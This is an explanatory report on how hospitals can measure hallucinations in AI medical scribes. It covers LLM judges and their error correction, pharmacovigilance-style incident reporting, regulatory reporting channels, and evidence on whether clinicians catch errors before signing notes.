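Suppose 1.5% of sentences are hallucinations, and a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 10,000 sentences there are 150 hallucinations, and the judge flags 135 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,850, which is about 493. Only 135 of the 628 flags are right, or about 21%. This share is the judge's positive predictive value:

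predictive value = (r × sensitivity) / [r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)]

Here r is the true hallucination rate. When r is low, specificity matters far more than sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags per 10,000 sentences | Correct flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 628 | 135 | 21% |
| 100% | 95% | 643 | 150 | 23% |
| 90% | 99% | 234 | 135 | 58% |
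| 90% | 99.9% | 145 | 135 | 93% |

At 20 sentences per note, the first judge would raise more than one flag per note. About four in five would be false alarms, so clinicians might soon stop reading the flags.

False alarms also accumulate within each note. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences and its mistakes are independent, a clean note of 20 sentences has a 64% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). Fox and colleagues tested a simple omission checker that was an extreme case. It flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because it looked for about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them all.

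### From flags to a hallucination rate

Counting needs less precision than warning, because a hospital can correct the total for the judge's known error rates. Now suppose that a judge labels whole notes, again with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and flags 15% of them. Some of the flags are false alarms, and some hallucinations have no flag. The flagged share is therefore:

flagged share = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

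Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, r = (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.85, or about 11.8%. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges.

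The correction can make a judge very useful for detecting drift. Dividing the change in the flagged share by 0.85 gives the change in the true rate. A hospital that drafts 25,000 notes a month could measure a month-to-month change to within about 0.7 percentage points if the judge's accuracy stayed the same. Human reviewers would have to check about 1,470 notes a month to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 11.5% to 15%.

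### What breaks the correction

The formula's accuracy depends on the sensitivity and specificity put into it, which can be wrong from the start if the judge has the same weaknesses as the drafter. A language model that misreads a phrase when writing a note may misread it the same way when checking the note. In the 2025 test of VeriFact, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the summaries and judged them.

Suppose the judge finds 90% of the errors that researchers plant in test notes but only 60% of the errors the scribe makes. If the true rate is 11.8%, the judge will flag about 11.5% of notes, and the formula will give an estimate of 7.6%. Using a judge from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but measuring the reduction requires testing the judge on the scribe's own errors.

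Errors in the source cause a different problem. If a note repeats a transcription error, such as the ten-minute facemask, the judge will label the claim Supported. Reviewers who calibrate the judge from the same transcript will agree with it, so its measured accuracy will be very high while the error stays in the note. Calibration therefore has to use the audio. For discharge summaries, the source is the patient's record, and Chung and colleagues warn that an outdated diagnosis in an old note can count as evidence for a false claim.

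Updates to the judge can also produce a false trend. If an update lowers specificity from 95% to 92%, the flagged share will rise from 15% to 17.6% even though the notes are no worse. A formula that still assumes 95% specificity will then give a hallucination rate of 14.9%, up from 11.8%. Switching to another model can have a much larger effect. In Fox and colleagues' study of three commercial scribes, two judges from different developers applied the same strict instruction to the same 115 notes. One flagged errors in 27.8% of the notes and the other in 54.8%.

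A change to the scribe can invalidate the calibration even if the judge stays the same, because errors from a new drafting model may be easier or harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mistake in the assumed accuracy is divided by the formula's denominator, J. A three-point mistake in specificity shifts the corrected rate by about three points when J is 0.85 and by almost nine when J is 0.3.

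Fiedler found that J can vary greatly with the model under test. On biology exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In his tests, using one calibration for both models could lead to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A hospital that compares two scribes, or the same scribe before and after an update, therefore needs human-reviewed notes from each scribe or version.

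### Calibration and what it costs

The remedy is to compare the judge's labels regularly with those of human reviewers. The hospital draws notes at random, as in a sample audit, and reviewers check them against the audio without seeing the judge's labels. The sample has to include notes that the judge passed.

Hiding the labels matters because reviewers may accept anything presented to them as a suspected error. Fox and colleagues gave two clinicians a total of 46 suspected errors from the commercial scribes' notes. The clinicians accepted 45 as genuine, including all 13 that the AI judges had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether nearly all the errors were real or the clinicians were inclined to agree.

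Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from calibrating the judge in the final estimate. In one example, a judge with error rates of 10% and 30% needs about 200 human-labelled cases to give a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, no matter how many more cases it labels alone.

At 15 minutes per note, human reviewers need 50 hours to check 200 notes. If the true hallucination rate is 11.8%, they could estimate it to within about 4.5 percentage points without an AI judge. If the hospital also used those 200 notes to calibrate a judge and then ran it on every note, the margin would narrow only to about 3.7 points. The judge saves much more work if its calibration remains valid for several months, but the hospital can confirm that only by having people review more notes.

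Another method, called PPI++, gets more from the same reviews. It starts from the rate that the reviewers found and adjusts it if the judge flagged their sample more or less often than notes in general:

estimate = reviewers' rate + λ × (flagged share of all notes − flagged share of reviewed notes)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the reviewers'. Suppose reviewers find hallucinations in 12% of their sample, and the judge flags 16% of that sample but 15% of all notes. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so with a λ of about 0.7 the estimate falls to 11.3%. In this example, the margin of error would be about 2.9 points. Without the judge, reviewers would have to check about 485 notes to get the same margin.

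In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable with judges too weak for the Rogan–Gladen formula. But Lee and colleagues show that methods like this can be biased if the reviewed notes differ from the rest, for example because they all come from one clinic. The Rogan–Gladen formula can still work when the proportion of bad notes differs between the reviewed notes and the rest, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. A hospital that reviews a new random sample each quarter can use PPI++ and avoid relying on an old calibration.

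Even 200 reviewed notes are too few to measure precisely how well a judge detects hallucinations, since only about 24 would contain one. If the judge flagged 22 of those 24, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 74% to 98%. Detection of serious hallucinations is even harder to measure because, at UC Davis's rate of 2.5%, the sample would include only about five. Researchers can plant more errors in test notes, as both Abridge and Fox and colleagues did, but planted errors may be a poor guide to real ones. Fox and colleagues set flagging thresholds on their planted errors and then applied them to notes from commercial scribes, but none of the thresholds transferred.

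## Reporting errors as drug reactions are reported

Researchers can plant only the errors they think of. In the fifth approach, clinicians and patients would report suspected hallucinations they come across in AI drafts to a national body. That body would pool the reports and search them for patterns, as medicines regulators do with suspected side effects.

The main argument for pooling reports is that a single hospital sees too few cases of a rare error to recognise a pattern. Suppose that in one note out of 10,000, a scribe writes "continue" for a drug the doctor has just stopped. A vendor that drafts a million notes a week would produce about 100 of these errors in that time. A hospital that drafts 25,000 notes a month would have two or three a month. If its staff reported one in twenty, its safety team would hear of a case about every eight months and might never connect it with the one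 before. At the same reporting rate, a national body would receive about five reports a week.

### How regulators find a signal

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm once they are on sale. It exists because trials before approval are too small to detect rare reactions. The 3/n rule for audits applies here too. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had harmed thousands of babies by the time doctors in Germany and Australia warned about it in 1961. Three years later, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting suspected reactions.

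Most of the evidence comes from spontaneous reports, which clinicians and patients choose to send. A usable report identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The reporter does not have to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. For an AI scribe, an equivalent report would identify a note, a reporter, a product (ideally with its model version) and a suspected error.

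Regulators receive too many reports to spot patterns by reading alone, so they also use software to look for reactions that come up unusually often with one medicine. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set out a simple method in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*. This invented example applies it to AI scribes:

| | Wrong-dose reports | Other reports | All reports |
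|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| All other scribes | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of wrong-dose reports in the two rows:

PRR = (40 / 200) / (60 / 1,200) = 20% / 5% = 4

The share of reports that involve wrong doses is four times as large for Scribe A as for its rivals, which is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 4. Evans and colleagues treated a drug-reaction pair as a possible signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected by chance, and it is above 50 for wrong doses with Scribe A.

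An analyst can calculate the PRR without knowing how many notes Scribe A drafted or what share of its errors users report. If users became twice as likely to report every kind of error, the counts would rise to 80 wrong doses in 400 reports, which is still 20%.

For the same reason, the PRR cannot show whether one scribe is worse than another overall. If Scribe A made twice as many errors of every kind, the counts would also be 80 in 400, and the ratio would stay at 4. The ratio can also rise when a product improves. If the vendor fixed a fault behind 100 of Scribe A's other reports, 40 of the remaining 100 reports would be about wrong doses. The PRR would double to 8, although dose errors had not become more common.

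### From a signal to a confirmed risk

A high PRR is a reason to investigate. Assessors read the individual reports and remove duplicates, since a doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same case. They check whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug and whether an illness could explain it. If a patient's symptoms stopped when she came off the drug and returned when she took it again, the evidence that the drug caused them is much stronger. Assessors then look for supporting evidence in trials and patient records. If they confirm the risk, the regulator can add a warning, restrict the drug's use or withdraw it.

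Investigators could test an AI scribe more directly than they can test most drugs. They could compare the note with the recording, then run the recording through the same version of the software many times to see how often the error recurs. But they would need the audio and the version number, and the hospital may have neither by the time the investigation starts.

Drug companies also have to review all the safety evidence on a product at set intervals. In the European Union, the default is every six months for the first two years on sale, once a year for the next two and every three years after that. The company estimates how many patients have taken the drug, describes new and continuing signals, and reassesses whether its benefits still outweigh its risks. A scribe vendor could write a similar report listing the notes each model version drafted, the complaints by type of error and the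 results of any audits.

### Active surveillance and the dabigatran reports

Spontaneous reports cannot give a rate, so regulators also use active surveillance, a planned search in a population of known size. The FDA's Sentinel system does this with the records of US insurers and health systems. Each organisation keeps its own data in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, which they run on their own computers before returning summary results. Because the records show who took a drug as well as who fell ill, the FDA can calculate how often users had a reaction.

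The blood thinner dabigatran shows how much the two methods can differ. After its US approval in 2010, the FDA received many more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older drug it was meant to replace. Southworth, Reichman and Unger reported in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (2013) that when the FDA checked the rates in Sentinel's pilot database, it found that bleeding in the brain or gut was roughly twice as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran.

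Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report another case, but they were watching dabigatran closely because it was new. The pilot analysis did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients did, and it found fewer brain bleeds with dabigatran than with warfarin but more major bleeding in the gut. The spontaneous reports were a good reason to investigate, but counting them could not have shown either result.

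A hospital that replaces one scribe with another could be misled in the same way, because clinicians may report the new tool's mistakes after years of silently correcting the old one's. To compare the two tools, the hospital needs random samples from both. Several hospitals could copy Sentinel's design by running the same audit locally and sharing only the counts, so that no recording would have to leave its hospital.

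### Why the number of reports is a poor guide

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors reported

The same number of reports can therefore come from rare errors that users often report or from common ones that they seldom do.

Only a small share of adverse drug reactions is reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with more complete counts of reactions. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

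The share also changes over time, sometimes abruptly. In 2007 the maker of New Zealand's standard thyroid tablet moved production to another country. The new tablets looked different but had the same active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (*Thyroxine*, 2009) found that New Zealand's regulator had received 14 reports of adverse reactions to the tablet in the previous 30 years. As patients' complaints spread through the media, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months. A news story about an invented diagnosis could similarly increase reports about a scribe, and an analyst who saw only the monthly totals might blame the latest model update.

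Medicines regulators usually have to estimate a drug's use from sales or prescriptions. AI scribe software can log every note, so vendors could give a national body an exact count. This would be an advantage over drug monitoring, but the share of errors reported would still be unknown.

That share may be even lower for hallucinations than for drug reactions. A drug reaction can make a patient ill enough to see a doctor, who may then suspect the drug, but an invented normal lung examination causes no symptoms. If the clinician notices it in the draft, she can delete it in seconds, and reporting it is extra work with no benefit to that patient. If she misses it, a colleague who reads the signed note later may not know that the sentence is false or that software wrote it.

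### What UCSF's physicians reported

The most detailed evidence on spontaneous reports about an AI scribe comes from comments that UCSF physicians typed in the Abridge app between June 2024 and October 2025. Dai and colleagues analysed only 467 comments from 50,123 visits (0.93%). The comments came from 55 of 470 physicians, one of whom wrote almost a third of them.

The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings, then checked the groups by hand. They first removed 77 comments that had nothing to do with safety, such as fragments like "Hi" and praise for the scribe. In one group, physicians commended it for including the final "s" in "restless legs syndrome". The software then sorted the other 390 comments into eight groups:

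| Main subject of the comments | Comments | Share of 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Medication names, doses and plans | 72 | 18.5% |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing parts of discussions, such as surgical options | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or histories attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
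| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| History of the illness, and plan | 28 | 7.2% |

The medication group included misspelled drug names, wrong doses and tapering instructions that lacked detail. The 18.5% is a share of comments, not of notes. The table also does not give a hallucination rate. Invented details appear in several groups, alongside omissions, spelling mistakes and complaints about layout. Some of the 390 comments that Dai and colleagues call safety-related are about missing telephone numbers for a sleep centre.

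The sleep medicine group appears to come largely from one specialist. It may mean that the scribe handles sleep medicine badly, or only that this physician was unusually willing to report problems. To reduce the influence of frequent commenters, the researchers kept at most ten comments from each physician. This limit affected five people, yet a sleep group of 13 comments still formed. At least two physicians must therefore have contributed to it, but two are hardly enough to judge the scribe's performance in a whole specialty.

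One persistent reporter could easily create a false signal in a national database too. Suppose a single physician had sent 30 of the 40 wrong-dose reports about Scribe A in the invented example. Without her reports, wrong doses would make up 10 of 170, or 5.9%, and the PRR would fall from 4 to 1.2. Analysts therefore need to know how many people sent the reports that produced a signal, which they can find out only if the database records who sent each one.

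In its first pass, the grouping software could not place 148 comments in any group and labelled them noise, although they clearly included safety problems. Software of this kind groups comments by similarity, so it could easily set aside the first report of a new and dangerous error. Dai and colleagues hope to build a system that identifies safety signals in real time, but a person would still have to read the comments that the software sets aside.

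UCSF also surveyed physicians who used AI scribes, most of which came from vendors other than Abridge. The researchers analysed 428 free-text answers from 279 physicians, about five times the number who had commented in the app. Some said the scribe prevented the slips they made when typing and listening at once. Others described wrong immunisation records and invented diagnoses, examination findings, dates and billing details. Asking every user directly reaches people who would never send a report themselves, although those who answer are still self-selected.

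### How many errors the comments could have covered

Dai and colleagues did not check the notes against recordings, so nobody knows how many of the 50,123 contained a hallucination. At UC Davis, physicians found hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts they rated. As a rough illustration, if the rate at UCSF were the same, about 5,760 of its drafts would have contained one. Even if each of the 467 comments had reported a hallucination in a different draft, they would have covered only about 8% of those drafts.

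The true share would be lower, because many comments were about other things. If only the 390 safety-related comments count, the maximum falls to 6.8%. The borrowed rate comes from another hospital and another group of physicians, and UCSF's rate could be well above or below it. Even if UCSF's rate were half as high, the comments could have covered at most about 16% of the hallucinations.

Physicians may be more likely to report serious errors. At UC Davis, 2.5% of drafts contained a hallucination at severity 4 or 5. The same rate at UCSF would mean about 1,250 such drafts. Even if all 467 comments had been about those drafts, nearly two-thirds of the serious hallucinations would have gone unreported.

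### Where people can report an AI error

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA runs, accepts reports from patients and professionals about both medicines and medical devices. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's regulators of health professionals, notes that the scheme covers safety concerns about software and AI. The Authority wants reports to distinguish, where possible, between faults in the product and problems with how people used it, such as poor training or a misunderstood output. With AI scribes, the two often occur together. For example, the software may add a nonexistent allergy to a note, and the doctor may sign the note without removing it.

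Whether the scheme covers an AI product depends on whether the product is a medical device, and most scribes are not medical devices under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance. Scribes' errors, which are the most important ones for this approach to collect, therefore appear to fall outside the best-known British channel for reporting them.

NHS England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service does not have that limit. NHS staff use it to record anything that harmed or could have harmed a patient, whatever the cause. Most hospital staff do so through their own incident software, which passes the record on. A false statement from a scribe would qualify even if the scribe is not a device. But analysts depend on reporters to mention the AI if they are to find such cases among the falls, delays and medication errors in the database. A nurse who finds a wrong dose in a signed note may not know that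 software drafted the note.

In the US, the FDA publishes reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain serious incidents, while clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI scribes are subject to device regulation in the US. The FDA warns that nobody can work out how common a problem is from these reports alone.

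Several research groups have searched MAUDE for problems with AI. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning, reported between 2015 and October 2021. A patient came to harm in 16% of the events. Faults in the device accounted for 93% of the events and problems with its use for 7%, but the problems with use were about four times as likely to cause harm. Most of the events (82%) involved problems with the data fed into the device, such as poor images, rather than with the algorithm. For a scribe, the equivalent would be a recording with background noise.

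*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices to see whether they contain enough detail to learn from. AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell. An AI-enabled device can also fail because of a cracked cable or a flat battery, and the person who reports it may not know which part failed.

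A third analysis, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), found fewer than a thousand reports for more than 800 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for most of the reports. Few reports about a device may mean that it is safe, that few hospitals use it or that nobody recognises its errors. The reporting categories (death, injury and malfunction) also suit a pump breaking down better than software slowly losing accuracy.

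These analyses mainly cover tools that interpret images or measurements. Their results are weak evidence of how often language models invent statements in notes, but they show what a reporting system for scribes would have to record. At a minimum, a report needs the model version, the draft before anyone edited it, the source and the final text. A clinician filling in a form from memory could supply very little of this, but scribe software could attach most of it automatically.

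ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies patient safety, already collects incident reports from hospitals. Taylor (2026) reported on 26 August, in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, that healthcare providers could now use ECRI's network to report AI-related risks. ECRI can accept a report whether or not the FDA regulates the tool. It also runs a patient safety organisation, and a 2005 federal law keeps much of what hospitals send to such organisations from being used in lawsuits. That protection can encourage candid reporting, but it also limits what outsiders can learn about a particular product.

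### What British clinicians and companies want

Many people who would use a British system for reporting errors think current postmarket surveillance is inadequate. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), published in June, summarises 761 responses from patients, professionals, healthcare providers, companies and others. In each group, 61% to 68% disagreed that the current surveillance framework was sufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent British opinion.

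Healthcare professionals told the Commission that incidents of all kinds go unreported, partly because of workload. Some did not know that the Yellow Card scheme covers medical devices. One called for a central system that "mirrors the MHRA Yellow Card system" and would accept reports of hallucinations, among other errors. Other respondents thought a national system would help people spot patterns across hospitals and find problems earlier. They also asked for guidance on what to report. Requiring a report for every misspelled name would soon overwhelm both hospital staff and the people who read the reports.

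Companies doubted that human reports would be enough. At a meeting that techUK held with the MHRA in February 2026, representatives of eight organisations said the Yellow Card scheme was poorly suited to AI because it is designed for products that do not change. They proposed building reporting into electronic record systems and requiring AI tools to log their own activity.

UCSF's experience supports part of that argument. Its physicians could already comment on a note inside the scribe's app, and 415 of 470 never did. A reporting button saves clinicians a trip to a separate website but gives them no reason to use it. A log can record events that nobody reports, such as a sentence deleted before signing, but it does not show whether the clinician deleted the sentence because it was false or because it was badly written.

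In September, the Commission recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It also wants more regular performance reporting on AI devices and a process for manufacturers to report declines in performance. That process would move regulated AI closer to the kind of periodic reporting used for drugs. Most scribes would need another arrangement, such as a clause in the hospital's contract with the vendor.

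When the government accepted the recommendations on 6 October, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI medical devices under the MHRA's supervision. This phase will focus on postmarket surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Legal duties to report are separate from these voluntary channels.

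### The investigation into scribes in English hospitals

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which announced its investigation of AI scribes in August, is also concerned about reporting. Before opening it, HSSIB reviewed published evidence and spoke to national bodies. Its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that hospitals are adopting scribes faster, while national work has focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. HSSIB also found signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not mature enough to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

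If so, a low number of reported incidents is weak evidence that scribes are safe. The investigators will focus on acute hospital care for adults and use an analysis method developed for AI systems in general. They have invited patients, families, carers and staff to describe their experiences. The responses should include cases that existing channels missed, but the investigators cannot calculate a hallucination rate from them either, because people with a bad experience have more reason to respond.

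A patient may be the only person who knows that she never had an operation mentioned in her letter. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), interim chief executive Rosie Benneyworth calls for patients and professionals to have "easy routes to raise concerns". Patients can use such a route to report an AI scribe's errors only if they see their notes and know that AI drafted them.

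### Following a report with an audit

Spontaneous reports are most useful for finding kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. UC Davis's audit form listed four categories of problem, all chosen in advance. UCSF's comment box had no set categories, and physicians used it to report tapering schedules that lacked detail and family histories that belonged to a carer. Some reports, such as those of data mixed between patients in Hyperscribe, need immediate action.

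For most errors the rate matters, and a hospital can measure it once reports have shown where to look. If several physicians complain about tapering instructions, the hospital can list every recent note in which a doctor prescribed a tapering dose, draw 100 at random and check them against the recordings. If 12 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%. After the vendor changes the model, the hospital can check another 100. Suppose only two of those are wrong, but complaints double because the first audit made physicians more alert. From the complaints alone, the hospital would conclude that the scribe had got worse, even though the two samples show a clear improvement.

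## Do clinicians catch hallucinations before signing?

How far a hospital can rely on sign-off depends on what share of hallucinations clinicians remove. Suppose 11.5% of drafts, about the share affected at UC Davis, contain one hallucination each. If clinicians remove 95% of the hallucinations, about 0.6% of signed notes will contain one. If they remove only a third, 7.7% will. In its guidance on scribes, the MHRA assumes that clinicians check their drafts, but few studies have measured how well they do it.

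### Drafts with known errors

Researchers can test reviewers directly by giving them drafts that contain known errors and checking which errors remain after review. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that used AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 messages with drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission.

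On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one fixed them all. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% thought them safe to use.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word. That is seven to nine of the 20 physicians per draft. Since 13 to 15 failed to fix each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text and left the error in.

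These results may understate how well clinicians catch errors in visit notes. The physicians had no visit to remember, so they lacked the main advantage of clinicians who sign their own notes. Some of the errors were omissions, which O'Kane and colleagues describe as particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. Physicians may also be more selective about using drafts in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and that nearly all needed editing.

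Physicians did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, though on a single error. Researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found one hallucination, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the statement, but the least experienced one left it in. The six omissions the researchers also found were probably minor, since the physicians left out the same items 58% of the time when they wrote the notes by hand.

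The best figures on errors in real records come from the dictated notes of 2016, in which physicians removed about half of the clinically significant errors that transcriptionists had missed. Zhou and colleagues found that between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, total errors fell by 59% in office notes but by only 16% in discharge summaries, while clinically significant errors fell by about half in both. Physicians may have ignored trivial slips in the discharge summaries while still correcting some of the important ones. All of these were mistakes in the physicians' own dictated words, which may be easier to recognise than a plausible sentence that a language model has added.

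### Over-reliance on AI suggestions

Automation bias can affect clinicians even when they have the source in front of them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced just under half the time.

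Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The group given suggestions with clinically significant errors planted by the researchers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

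Both experiments tested diagnosis, which calls for more judgement than checking whether a conversation included a particular statement. But a clinician who reads a draft note faces a similar temptation to accept it. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) argues that writing a note forces a doctor to select and connect the facts, while a fluent draft encourages the doctor to accept it quickly.

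Time pressure adds to the temptation to sign drafts without checking them carefully. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled time. If a clinician sees 20 patients in those eight hours, that is 39 seconds per visit, so spending 40 more seconds reading each draft would cancel the saving. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The title of Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) suggests that messages to patients involve the same trade-off.

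Resident physicians, who are still in specialist training, saved 94 minutes per eight hours in the same study. They therefore stand to save the most time by accepting drafts quickly, even though they have the least experience to help them notice mistakes.

### What the edit rate measures

Few hospitals could repeat such experiments every month, but scribe software can compare every draft with its signed note automatically. The vendor at UC Davis calculated how much of each note physicians had changed:

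edit rate = (words added + words replaced + words deleted) / words in the final note

Taylor and colleagues obtained this figure for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes, because technical problems prevented the vendor from supplying the rest. The median was 9.0%, and half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

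The share of words a physician changes is not a reliable measure of errors in the draft. A physician who changes 1.9% of the words may have excellent drafts or may barely read them, while one who changes 69.3% may be correcting many errors or rewriting accurate text in a preferred style. Ear, nose and throat specialists at UC Davis gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes that had editing data.

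The edit rate also gives every word equal weight. If a doctor changes "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus" in a 400-word note, the edit rate is 0.25%. If the doctor instead deletes a wordy but harmless paragraph, the rate could be 20%.

The untouched notes are just as ambiguous. If hallucinations were as common in them as in the drafts that physicians rated, about 16 of the 143 untouched notes entered the record with a hallucination. If physicians read them carefully and found nothing to correct, the number could be close to zero. Bala (2026) connects the untouched notes with the temptation to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. But physicians had no concerns about roughly two-thirds of the drafts they rated, so they could have left many more than 15% untouched without missing an error.

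Two studies from the University of California, Irvine, look at what the edits were for. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final text of 200 notes by 73 clinicians, including only notes that clinicians had edited. Of the 713 changed passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications, and only 7.2% tone or degree of certainty.

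Many of these edits look like corrections. One clinician changed an epilepsy drug's dose from "one pump" to 500 mg, and another changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. But the researchers had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were right. If a clinician adds a dose she never mentioned aloud, she is completing the note, not correcting a hallucination. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also compares drafts with final notes, but studies the shift from everyday to clinical wording.

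*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who used Abridge. Seventeen said they edited notes to keep the record accurate, while 25 mentioned billing, coding and legal requirements and 26 mentioned a more professional and concise style. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. Others described factual errors, such as a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's.

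Clinicians vary widely in how much checking they report. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK GPs who used scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documents and 16% said they corrected 10% or less. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, most GPs reported adjusting nearly every summary, and almost all had to type the physical examination themselves. These reports suggest that many GPs read their drafts, but they don't measure how many errors the GPs missed, because people can report only the errors they notice.

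Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both heavily edited and untouched notes over time for early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. To interpret the trend, a hospital also needs to know how often the drafts are wrong. If the share of untouched notes doubles in a year but an audit finds as many hallucinations in the drafts as before, clinicians have probably become less careful. If the audit finds far fewer, they may have less to correct.

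### Errors that patients found

Some hallucinations get past the clinician. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes several examples collected in 2026 by Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told of a disease the test had not found. Another summary recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In a third case, the scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one.

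Patients were often the ones who noticed errors. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a healthcare professional describes finding a misdiagnosis in a summary of their own care. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. A patient without medical training might have believed the summary.

These cases prove that sign-off can fail, but they do not show how often. Healthwatch received 44 stories from people who chose to respond, and not all were about errors. One person wrote that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes' summaries are more or less accurate than clinicians' own.

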